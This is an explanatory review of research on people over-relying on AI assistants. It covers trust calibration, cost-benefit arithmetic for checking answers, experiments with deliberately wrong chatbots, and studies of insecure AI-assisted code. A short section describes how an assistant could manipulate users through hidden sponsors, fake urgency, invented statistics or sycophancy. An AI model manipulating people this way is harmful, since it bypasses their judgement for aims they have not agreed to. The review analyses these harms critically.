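# Over-reliance on AI assistants and the risk of manipulation

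## What over-reliance and manipulation mean, and how they are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to a request. Many people use them as on-demand assistants, which means using them for a single job, such as a summary, an answer or a piece of code. Research on this kind of use deals with two risks. Over-reliance means that the person accepts wrong output. Manipulation means that the output changes what the person believes or does by bypassing or weakening their reasoning.

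Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to summarize a lease. If the summary gives the notice period as one month when the lease requires three, and she plans her move around one month, she has over-relied on the assistant. Suppose instead that the summary describes the lease accurately but adds, without evidence, that flats like this one go within a day. If she signs that evening because of the remark, the assistant has steered her. A programmer who asks for a function runs the same two risks. The code may fail on an input that nobody tried, or it may send the work through a paid service whose owner has an undisclosed deal with the assistant's developer.

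### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Reliance is acting on an assistant's output, a behaviour that an observer can record. Trust is a person's belief that the assistant will be right or helpful, and researchers have to ask about it or infer it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review of how people work with machines, distinguishes the two by treating trust as an attitude: beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if time and effort allow. Trust and reliance therefore don't always occur together. Someone in a hurry may use output she doubts, and someone who trusts an assistant may still do a job by hand because typing the request would take longer.

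Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the assistant matches how often it is right. Overtrust is more trust than the assistant's accuracy justifies. Lee and See also described specificity, which is how closely a person ties trust to a particular function of a machine. A user who trusts an assistant equally with grammar and tax law shows little specificity.

For a single piece of output there are four possible outcomes.

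| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Filling in this table from an experiment is difficult because a participant who agrees with the assistant's wrong answer may have followed the assistant or made the same mistake by herself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 of them dealt with this by asking participants for an answer before the advice and again after it. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. This method is less realistic, since the tenant asks for a summary because she has not read the lease and so has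 no informed first answer to give. Raees and Papangelis also concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely appropriately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which features of the task changed people's reliance without a matching change in the trust they reported.

According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), measures based on outcomes alone cannot distinguish a user who relied on the AI for good reasons from one who complied blindly. Some questions also have no right answer to score against. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that the line between proper use and over-reliance becomes unclear when people ask about their own lives.

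### The arithmetic of errors and checks

Let p be the probability that the assistant is right, and let o be the share of its wrong answers that users accept. The share of all answers that end up as adopted errors is then

(1 − p) × o.

One laboratory experiment with a chatbot that was often wrong found an over-reliance rate of about o = 0.8. At that rate, if the assistant is right half the time, users accept wrong answers in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all cases. If it is right 95% of the time, they do so in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. Because the same over-reliance rate can go with a tenfold difference in harm, a figure for o means little without p.

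*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) defines overreliance risk as how often a model is overconfident multiplied by how often people rely on confidently worded answers. The average risk across languages was nearly 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

When p improves, o may rise, because people who have seen an assistant succeed many times may stop checking its answers. At p = 0.95 this can add few errors per answer, since even a user who accepts everything adopts errors in only 5% of cases. But the formula gives errors per answer, so someone who responds to the better assistant by asking it ten times as many questions adopts as many errors as before.

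Whether to check is a separate calculation. Verification means comparing output with a source, a test or one's own reasoning before using it. Let d be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss that finding it prevents, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose the tenant's assistant gets notice periods right 95% of the time, and that spending half an hour with the lease would give her a 60% chance of catching a mistake if there is one. Acting on the wrong notice period would cost her two extra months' rent, or £2,000. Checking therefore saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60, so if she values the half hour at £20, she should read the lease. At these odds, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost her more than about £670, so she should not bother checking a summary of a club newsletter.

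She decides whether to check using her own estimate of p. If she believes that the assistant is right 99% of the time, the check seems worth only £12, so she skips it. Overtrust does harm here by making her estimate wrong, even though her arithmetic is correct. The formula also leaves out the chance that a clumsy check leads her to reject a correct summary.

Some over-reliance is therefore sensible. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, considers a simulated user who knows that the assistant is right in 80% of cases, partly right in 10% and wrong in 10%. If accepting answers without checking is the best policy at those odds, the user still has an expected over-reliance score of 0.15 (0.1 × ½ for the partly right answers plus 0.1 × 1 for the wrong ones). Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the value a user loses compared with the best available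 choice. Most experiments with people cannot measure regret, because nobody knows what the participants' time is worth to them, so they count accepted errors instead. These counts measure exposure to harm, but do not by themselves show that anyone made a poor choice.

How much people actually weigh costs this way is an empirical question. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they do so unconsciously, and uses this idea to account for earlier experiments in which an AI system's explanations did not reduce over-reliance. An explanation does not reduce c if following it takes as much effort as doing the task alone.

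### From autopilots to language models

These ideas come from research on machines much simpler than a chatbot. Lee and See opened their review with two cases of people relying too much on automation. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for a day after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The review also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Human-factors researchers call such over-reliance misuse, and they call the rejection of useful automation disuse.

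*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and it arises when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgement. It produces errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. A tenant who relies on a summary of a lease could make either error, by acting on a false notice period or by missing a repair clause that the summary left out.

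*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways language models have changed the problem of over-reliance. Most earlier experiments on AI advice used systems that gave a single label, such as a diagnosis, which a person could accept or reject. A language model writes whole paragraphs that may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and both sentences read equally smoothly. It also responds on any topic, so its success with one kind of request can lead people to think it is competent at all of them.

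This means p in the formulas is no longer a single number. An engineer can test an autopilot or a diagnostic program on the one task it performs and publish an error rate. An assistant has a different p for each kind of question, and few users have any way to look it up. Users also learn little about it from experience. Biswas's model assumes that they learn the truth about an answer only when they verify it, and that unverified use leaves them with a noisier and more favorable impression. This assumption is plausible, since the tenant who never opens the lease has no bad experience to learn from until she moves out.

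*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) observes that a chatbot user can look up a fact in seconds, whereas in many older settings nobody could check the machine at the moment of decision. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these mistakes become harder to detect as the output grows more convincing. If so, the error rate (1 − p) and the chance that a check catches an error (d) both fall, a check is worth less on average, and the errors that remain are the ones that checking is least likely to catch.

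### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Over-reliance requires a wrong answer but steering does not, so the four-outcome table cannot capture steering. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and much of it is harmless or useful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the aim and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so people change their minds only if the evidence survives their own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is a separate category because it takes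 options away.

Other accounts emphasize concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies the critical feature as the covert pursuit of an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

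An assistant can meet one of the two criteria without the other. A shop's AI assistant that displays a fake countdown has an obvious aim, but it still pressures the customer to decide before she has thought it over. An assistant with a secret sponsor might give only true reasons for buying the sponsor's product. The secrecy keeps the customer from trusting the advice less or asking what the assistant left out, as she would if she knew about the sponsor, so this is not simply rational persuasion, even though each reason is sound. Hidden aims are therefore a means of manipulation, as false urgency is.

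Manipulation can do harm through its process, its outcome or both. An assistant that uses a made-up statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting does harm through the process, but perhaps none through the outcome. The distinction matters in law because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers measure process and outcome separately, by counting how often a model uses manipulative cues and recording how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. The outcome measure includes any change, whether a trick or a good argument caused it.

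Personalisation means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the individual recipient. It can be used to explain something clearly or to appeal to a private fear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It fits definitions of manipulation poorly because it can occur without anyone intending it.

### Kinds of evidence

To learn whether an assistant changed a person's decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. The best way to find out is a randomised experiment, which assigns people to groups by chance so that, on average, the groups differ only in what the researchers did to them. What the result means depends on what the control group was given. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the difference between the groups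 measures only what a conversation with the model added to one-sided reading, not the model's whole influence.

Experiments on over-reliance usually plant errors in the assistant's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three, chosen at random, correctly and the other three wrongly. Because the researchers knew which answers were wrong, they could measure o directly. However, this design fixed p, the chance that an answer was correct, at 0.5, far below what people expect of a good assistant. Participants also earned only £0.10 for each question answered, so a mistake cost them little. This put L, the loss from a mistake in the second formula, close to zero, and a busy person might reasonably not check. Further evidence is needed before applying rates from such a study to a hospital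 or a law firm, especially since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to pick the most striking of many results afterwards, but it cannot fix a weak design.

Surveys reach people in their ordinary lives but record only what those people report. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, recruited largely through a university and LinkedIn, about false but plausible output. Of those who used language models, 49% said their trust was unchanged and 31% described a significant loss. Some of the 31% apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw the example of a false answer. Such replies don't show whether anyone checked the models'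 answers more afterwards.

Conversation logs record how people actually use assistants. *LLMs as Oracles* used chat histories donated by participants to show that people underestimate how much they turn to assistants as authorities on personal questions. But logs don't show what users do outside the chat, such as opening a lease in another window to check an answer. Earlier work relied on people's own unreliable reports of whether they had looked anything up, so Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited.

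## Answering questions with a chatbot that is often wrong

The over-reliance rate of about 80% in the arithmetic above comes from an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short reasoning puzzles and let them ask a chatbot for help, having secretly altered it to give wrong answers about half the time. Their preprint describes three preregistered experiments and a small extra online sample, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total, where a trial is one person's attempt at one puzzle.

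The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes a little work. Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, gives the best-known example. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The right answer is 5p, which makes the bat £1.05. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles because many people have seen the famous ones before.

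The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, running inside the survey page. For each puzzle, a hidden instruction made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it before typing their own answer.

### How often people accepted wrong answers

In Study 1, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory, 121 without a chatbot and 238 with one. Those with a chatbot consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where its advice would be right and 52.8% of those where it would be wrong. When they consulted it, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without one.

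The 79.8% figure is easy to misread because it covers only the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. They answered nearly half the puzzles without consulting it. Of all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, they asked for that answer and accepted it on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798), so the title of Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* overstates the result.

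Some participants who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would have gone wrong anyway, since people without a chatbot missed more than half the puzzles. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better guide to the chatbot's influence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, although participants asked for it on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't open it, the whole fall came from the puzzles on which they asked, and accuracy on those fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. If these participants would otherwise have been right about 46% of the time, like the people without a chatbot, wrong advice reduced their right answers by roughly 60%. By the same calculation, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

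In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, they gave some participants immediate feedback and a bonus for right answers.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
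| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Shaw and Nave pooled all the trials in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. People accepted the answer in 73.2% of these trials, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. The acceptance rate is lower than the 79.8% in Study 1 because the pool includes the conditions of the later studies, above all the bonus and feedback. The total rejection rate, whether or not people then solved the puzzle, was 26.8% in the pool and 20.2% in Study 1.

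### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, each of the 485 participants attempted one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Correct advice from the chatbot more than made up for this. Among people who consulted it at least twice, those under time pressure were right 71.3% of the time when its advice was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot often, so they may differ in other ways from those who rarely used it.

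The time limit did not clearly make people accept more wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% without it), but it did make them less likely to reject a wrong answer and then solve the puzzle. In the pooled data, people under time pressure did this in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave a wrong answer of their own. People may have had enough time in thirty seconds to doubt an answer but not to find a better one.

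In Study 3, which had 450 participants, some people earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They had become more selective rather than more suspicious of everything the chatbot produced.

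Wrong advice still hurt participants, who solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot would mislead them, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they attempted without it. The design leaves open whether the money or the feedback was responsible for the effect, because the same people got both. Money gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes.

### "Cognitive surrender"

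Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's head. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. They do not claim that surrender is always a mistake, since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice.

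The distinction between surrender and offloading concerns how a person thinks, but Shaw and Nave measured it by the person's answer. If someone accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, they counted it as surrender. If someone rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, they counted it as offloading. Someone who thinks about the bat and ball for a minute, settles on 10p and then finds that the chatbot agrees therefore counts as surrendering, although she did the reasoning herself. Someone who copies a right answer without reading the puzzle isn't counted. The 73.2% is sound as an over-reliance rate but weak evidence about how much thinking people did.

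It is also unclear how much the term "surrender" adds to the older idea of automation bias. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias covers particular errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating, but the acceptance rates fit either description.

In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems) had about a quarter of the odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that acceptance depended both on what people expected of the chatbot and on how easily they could spot its mistakes.

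### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would rather have given no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

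The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model made by StepFun, and participants never saw its name. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model almost always got them wrong. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice, but they don't estimate how often current assistants give it.

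In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. In the repeat, access to advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. Two other results are often reported alongside this one but come from different data. Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the pooled conditions without payment. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in Study 2, the only one of the five experiments that measured it.

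The fall in accuracy means that some people gave a wrong answer where they would otherwise have given a right one, rather than using the advice only to fill gaps in their knowledge. Participants' scores were close to what pure copying would produce. They saw one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. For two of the questions, one of the three was at least partly right under the researchers' scoring (a green turtle, and a white football kit with blue trim), so someone who copied everything would have scored between 6% and 11%. The unpaid groups that saw stored answers scored between 7% and 11% in the three studies that reported their scores.

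Confidence ratings changed the most. Without AI, people in Study 2 rated their confidence at 29.6 on average and got 27.6% of the questions right, so as a group their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, they rated it at 75.9 and got 10.0% right. Some of the low ratings without AI presumably came from people who had written "I don't know", but this can't explain much of the difference. Even if all of those people had rated their confidence at zero, the others would have averaged only about 36.

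In three of the experiments, some participants also gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" responses less when advice was available, but none of the three experiments found this. Payment did have a modest effect overall. In Study 3, where a reminder of the rule accompanied every question, it raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Payment also led people to ask for advice less often, and it raised the accuracy of those with access to AI by 5 to 7 percentage points across the three experiments.

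That fell far short of offsetting the harm. Under the payment rule in Study 2, the average participant with access to advice would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for those without it.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries appear above search results. The share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with it. The effect therefore occurs even when people have not chosen to ask for advice.

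In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro described the behaviour as "outsourcing the judgment altogether". He said people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own. His experiments don't test that contrast, since no group received the same answers from a person, and many participants had no opinion about Monica's car to combine with the AI's answer. Without a comparison group, neither these experiments nor the puzzle studies can show that AI misleads people more than a confident stranger or a bad web page would.

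### Was it reasonable to accept the answers?

The people who used these chatbots had no reason to expect one that was wrong half the time, let alone nearly always. If the assistants they normally use get most short questions right, accepting answers without checking may be a sensible habit, and they will bring it to the laboratory. Researchers who substitute a far worse assistant without telling them will then record a high over-reliance rate.

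Whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what a person can know at the time, and the participants did not know that someone had picked questions to defeat the model. Marcoccia and colleagues are therefore wrong to reply that the disappearance of "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. Under the payment rule, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with access to advice rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, and someone who really has that chance of being right should answer. Their mistake was believing the advice too much, and their decision to answer followed from that belief. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

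The objection also applies to the puzzle experiments. In Study 1 the chatbot was right about half the time, and people without it were right 45.8% of the time. A participant of average ability would therefore have lost nothing by copying the chatbot, even if she knew how often it was wrong. The group with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, so access to it slightly improved people's results overall.

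On the other hand, the puzzles were easy to check. Adding 10p to £1.10 takes a few seconds and exposes the error, whereas someone who doesn't remember the turtle can't check the answer without looking it up. But participants in Study 1 earned nothing extra for a right answer, so their only reward for checking was the satisfaction of being right.

Shaw and Nave designed Study 3 partly to deal with this problem. If people accept answers because they think the chatbot is accurate, they should accept fewer once feedback shows that it is often wrong. Participants did accept fewer, which supports the idea that expectations matter, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that surrender persists. However, each participant had only six puzzles with the chatbot, about three of them with wrong advice. Someone who consulted it half the time would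 have received one or two wrong answers in the whole experiment, perhaps as late as the last puzzle, which is little evidence to overturn a habit built up over months of ordinary use.

A stronger test would give groups chatbots with different error rates and tell some of the groups the rate. Neither team did this, so the figures of 73% and 80% describe only people who used an unusually inaccurate assistant without warning. People might accept a larger or smaller share of a more accurate assistant's errors. The tasks also limit the findings, because brainteasers without a context may not capture the kind of reflection that matters in messier, real-life decisions, according to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026).

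The objection can explain why people accepted so many answers, but the small gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is still a problem. The gap would be 100 points for someone who checked perfectly and zero for someone who never checked. It was 12.9 points in Study 1 and smaller in the control groups of the later studies. If participants were following their everyday habits, those habits provide little protection when an assistant is wrong, even if that is rare. The gap was 34.5 points in the group with a bonus and feedback, which shows that many people could tell right from wrong answers when they had a reason to try. So the small gaps in the other groups seem to result mostly from how seldom people check, and less from how well they can.

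The findings on confidence are harder to dismiss, because people's ratings did not reflect whether the chatbot had misled them. In Study 3 of the puzzle experiments, where people rated their confidence after each answer, participants solved 74.4% of the puzzles with right advice and 37.7% of those with wrong advice, but Shaw and Nave found no significant difference in confidence between the two. People were still somewhat more often right when they felt surer. In Study 1, too, overall confidence did not fall significantly as the number of puzzles with wrong advice rose. The high average rating of 76 is weaker evidence by itself, because it might only reflect a fair guess that chatbots are right about three times in four.

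People who can't check everything are likely to check what they feel unsure about. Shaw and Nave suggest that assistants could display confidence scores or signs of uncertainty to prompt a second look, though they did not test this. Without such a prompt, a user who relies on her own doubts would be no more likely to check her answer when following the chatbot made it wrong than when following it made it right.

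## Writing secure code with an AI assistant

Unlike most users of an assistant, programmers can check its work by running the code. This takes little effort and exposes many mistakes, since anyone can see a crash or a wrong total, but it exposes few security faults. A website that stores passwords as plain text logs people in just as well as one that scrambles them first. A quick test run has a high chance of finding an error (d in the second formula above) if the code doesn't work, and a chance close to zero if the code works but lets an attacker in.

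Much of the concern about assistants and security goes back to a Stanford University experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for six short tasks. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague and graded the other five by hand.

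| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the comparison group was so small that one person changes its percentages by seven points. Perry and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes. In that model, people with the assistant had about half the odds of writing a secure answer. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference, was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval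 runs from about 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds, so it just includes no effect. Perry and colleagues describe the assisted code in their abstract as "significantly less secure", which is true of particular mistakes on single tasks but not of the pooled result.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without.

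### How working code can be insecure

The file task shows how a programmer can hand in unsafe code even after testing it and seeing it work. Participants had to write a function that takes a file's path and opens the file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens files, then added the rule about the folder. The assistant produced code that rejected any path that did not begin with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it.

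This code passes the obvious tests, opening /safedir/notes.txt and refusing /private/payroll.txt. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so /safedir/../private/payroll.txt begins with the right characters and still leads to the payroll file. A shortcut inside the folder that points to a file elsewhere also gets past the check. Secure code works out where a path really leads before comparing it with the permitted folder. The participants who did this either already knew about it or found it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less.

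In the assisted group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among people whose answers were insecure. On the signing task, the ratings were 1.0 and 3.5. The ratings for secure answers come from very few people, four of the 33 participants (12%) on the file task and one (3%) on the signing task.

People also did better when they reworked their prompts by describing the task in detail, supplying the first line of the function they wanted, or asking for small helper functions. People who used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt tended to do worse. Of the secure answers, 87% differed considerably from the closest code the assistant had produced.

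Security knowledge could explain all of these patterns, because a programmer who knows what secure code looks like will distrust bad suggestions, edit them and ask for something better. The patterns therefore don't show that distrust or careful prompting made the code safer. In the pooled model, people who had not taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security, although the researchers had introduced the tasks as security-related.

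### A contemporary study with a smaller effect

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment that researchers at New York University ran at about the same time. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker overwrite data. Half of the students had an assistant that used a smaller Codex model to suggest the next lines as they typed. Three of the researchers then read every submission and recorded the security bugs.

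The researchers tested whether the assistant raised the number of severe bugs per line of code by more than 10%. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, they narrowly could not (p = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line. The 10% limit is a convention borrowed from medical trials, and a bank might want a stricter one. The result also depends on the measure, since the assisted students had slightly more severe bugs per function (2.21 against 2.09).

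Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the 564 bugs in the assisted students' programs came from. The students had typed 63% of them and accepted 36% from the assistant. Since the students had typed 60% of the code, the assistant's lines were about as buggy as their own.

The tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Students working in C make many memory errors without an assistant, which leaves less room for an assistant to make their code worse. Several of the Stanford tasks depended on one decision, such as which software library to use for signing a message. The assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, and a programmer who takes code directly from the assistant may never see the warning. In the one Stanford task in C, the assistant often replied in JavaScript, and nobody copied its output directly.

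The studies also differed in how the assistant worked and how much time participants had. People are more likely to edit short suggestions inside their own program than a complete answer in a separate window, and they have more time to reconsider in two weeks than in two hours. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their data can't show which mattered. The studies may not disagree much anyway, since the Stanford confidence interval includes zero effect.

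### Experiments with later assistants

Codex is older than ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a newer assistant, Google's Gemini. They hired freelance developers through Upwork and analysed results from 159 of them, 53 in each of three groups: no AI, free Gemini and paid Gemini. Everyone wrote part of a website where visitors could register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers told all three groups to pay attention to security.

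The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five common faults it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant, though the gap between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). The table shows the share of working solutions with each fault.

| Fault | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
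|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Visitors can slip commands to the database into a form (SQL injection) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Visitors can plant code that runs in other people's browsers (cross-site scripting) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Other websites can send requests in a logged-in visitor's name (request forgery) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| The site accepts input without checking it properly | 83% | 90% | 78% |

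Gemini users stored passwords more safely and left fewer openings for SQL injection, but nearly everyone in all three groups left the site open to request forgery. Nineteen developers said they had taken measures against SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery, so Gemini may have helped mainly with dangers that developers already had in mind.

Developers who reported security experience surprised the researchers by scoring lower (1.95) than those who reported none (2.20). Jost and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have made them less careful. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.058 in its text and 0.151 in its results table, both above 0.05. The gap also came almost entirely from the group with paid Gemini, where 19 people without security experience averaged 2.68 and 31 people with it averaged 2.00. Without AI, the two averages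 were 1.80 and 1.81. If overconfidence were the cause, it should have lowered scores there too, unless it affects only how people treat an assistant's suggestions. People without security experience may have followed Gemini's advice more readily, or the gap may be due to chance. General programming experience, by contrast, was associated with significantly higher scores.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. On the harder task, which involved connecting a program to a Gmail account, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The standard was strict, since a solution failed if it lacked even one protection. Even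 so, nobody's code for opening an encrypted connection checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, a check that stops an impostor from intercepting the traffic.

### Watching professionals at work

The experiments compare finished programs, while *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people write them. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task descriptions did not mention security. The paper says in several places that all 14 engineers also left it out of their first prompts, though one passage says 12 of the 14 did. They had just been interviewed about security, so they had not simply forgotten about it.

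Two engineers caught problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that Gemini's code for editing a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task, then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned of a kind of attack he had not considered. People who know the field may be more likely to ask for such a check. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), participants with high security expertise more often asked ChatGPT whether their code was secure.

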